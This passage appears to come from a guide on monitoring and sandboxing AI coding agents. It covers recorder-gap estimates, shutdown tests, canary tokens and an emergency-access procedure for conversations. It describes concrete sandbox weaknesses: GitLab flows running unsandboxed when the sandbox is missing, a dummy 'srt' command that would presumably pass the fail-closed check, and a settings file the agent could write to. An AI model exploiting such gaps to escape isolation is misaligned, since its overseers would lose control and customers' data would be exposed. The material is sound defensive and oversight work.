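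In a test session, the company can turn on detailed recording in the guest, match individual connections between the guest's and proxy's records, and estimate how many are in neither. Suppose the guest records 450 connections, the proxy records 480, and 432 appear in both. The proxy recorded 432 of the guest's 450, or 96%. If it recorded the same share of all connections, the total was 480 / 0.96 = 500. The two recorders together found 498, so two connections are probably in neither record.

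The estimate assumes that the recorders fail independently. If the same burst of activity overwhelms both, they will miss more than the estimate suggests. King and colleagues compared their log with a second record of which container each process belonged to. This was a good check for mixed-up sessions, but both records came from the same host kernel, so a compromised kernel could have falsified both.

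### Stopping the recorder, and GitLab's silent gap

Next the company stops each recorder during a running session and, in a separate test, prevents it from starting. If the guest recorder disappears, the host should pause the virtual machine within two checks (ten seconds). If the proxy stops, no traffic should leave the sandbox.

GitLab's agent platform shows why a monitoring plan needs testing. Its automated agent jobs, called flows, use Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime to restrict file access and filter network requests. If the software is missing from a project's container image or lacks the privileges it needs, the flow runs without it by default. The agent can then reach any site that its machine can reach. GitLab puts a warning in the job log, but people have little reason to read the log of a job that succeeded. Any recorder that relied on the same filter would also record nothing.

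GitLab has since added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, the job fails instead, and a project can't turn the requirement off in its own configuration. But the setting checks for a command called srt, and a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does. A dummy srt that just ran the agent would presumably pass. GitLab therefore says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects, and suggests a firewall on the host to limit what unsandboxed jobs can reach. The company in the example should try a forbidden connection and confirm that the proxy refuses it, rather than check that a program with the right name is present.

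The sandbox's settings need protection too. GitLab's documentation from May 2026 shows the settings file in a directory the agent could write to. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes moving the file to a directory the agent can't write to.

Refusing to run can interrupt work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a change to GitLab's default configuration required a type of connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. New projects with the sandbox on couldn't start flows. Staff will be tempted to turn the protection off during an outage like that, so the company should decide beforehand who may do so. For sessions with customers' code, it is safest to allow nobody to turn it off. GitLab is already this strict about tool permissions. According to its *Agent tool governance*, the agent gets no tools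 if the system persistently fails to work out which rules apply.

### Planting a marked record

The last test checks the staff. The company creates a fake customer session containing a unique phrase and an access token that grants no access and raises an alarm if anyone tries it. Testers then reach the session's record in every way they can think of. They open it through the review tool, find it in a search, query the database directly and restore it from a backup.

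Each access should appear in a log that the testers can't alter, with a name, a time and a reason. A missing entry for the database query would mean an administrator could read customers' records unnoticed. If the alarm on the token goes off and the log shows no access, someone has obtained a copy by a route the testers didn't think of. The company should also search for the phrase after the retention period ends, including in backups.

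### Changing one assumption at a time

If the company uses containers instead of microVMs, it can move its file and process rules from the guest to the host kernel, and it no longer needs the hypervisor check. Because the agent shares that kernel, the company should send each record to another machine immediately and keep the proxy on separate hardware. The recorder also has access to every file name, so it should still keep only rule matches. Retention and access to conversations stay the same.

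With confidential VMs, the network and session records don't change, but a monitor inside the protected machine has to replace the hypervisor check. Customers have to approve that monitor and the proxy's certificate before they send anything. Access to conversations stays the same unless the model server moves to protected hardware too.

An employer that monitors its own staff can use most of the same recorders. NVIDIA's design for employers gives each person a virtual machine and starts with login controls, network limits and central logging. It later adds controls inside the machine, including a check, before every action, that the rules are active. But with one machine per person, every record identifies an employee, and the employer also holds the keys that would otherwise belong to the customer. The main decisions are who in the company may see the records, and for what purpose. Line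 managers shouldn't have access, and the employer should rule out using the records in performance reviews. Employees need the same notice that customers got in the original plan.

The employer may already have more data than it needs. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says administrators can get traces of every agent run through an interface, so the employer has to restrict access to that interface as well. Nearly all log entries arrive within 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop an upload. OpenAI may also deliver an entry more than once, so anyone counting known actions first has to use the event numbers to remove duplicates.

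### Emergency access to a conversation

Suppose a hospital reports at 14:00 that someone entered its server at 02:10 that morning from one of the company's addresses. Using the connection log, the company narrows 10,000 sessions to one and finds that this session received 40 MB from the server. It can stop the session, suspend the account and tell the hospital what it found without reading any of the customer's content. It needs to read the conversation to find out whether the customer asked for the break-in.

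1. **Request.** The head of the investigation names the session, the hour to read and the question to answer, and explains why the other records can't answer it.
2. **Approval.** If the company can reach the customer and has no reason to suspect it, the customer decides. Otherwise the company's privacy officer and an outside trustee must both agree. Each holds half of a recovery key, and neither works on the investigation.
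3. **Reading.** Two named investigators read the part of that conversation from 01:40 to 02:40, on a machine that prevents copying. A log records everything they open. Reading more requires a new request.
4. **End.** Access expires after 24 hours, and an extension needs the same approval again. When the case closes, the company deletes the decrypted text, apart from passages it must keep as evidence.
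5. **Notice.** Within 72 hours, the company tells the customer what the investigators read and why. It can wait longer only if a court forbids notice or if telling the customer would warn a suspect. The trustee reviews any delay every week.

The recovery key weakens the customer's protection, because the privacy officer and the trustee could together unlock a conversation without permission. The company has to disclose this before the first session and could let customers refuse the recovery key. If a customer who had refused it came under suspicion, the company would have only its other records to investigate with.

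Emergency access also depends on someone noticing the incident in time. If the hospital took two months to report the break-in, the company could still identify the session and the amount of data, but the conversation that might explain why it happened would have been deleted about six weeks earlier.
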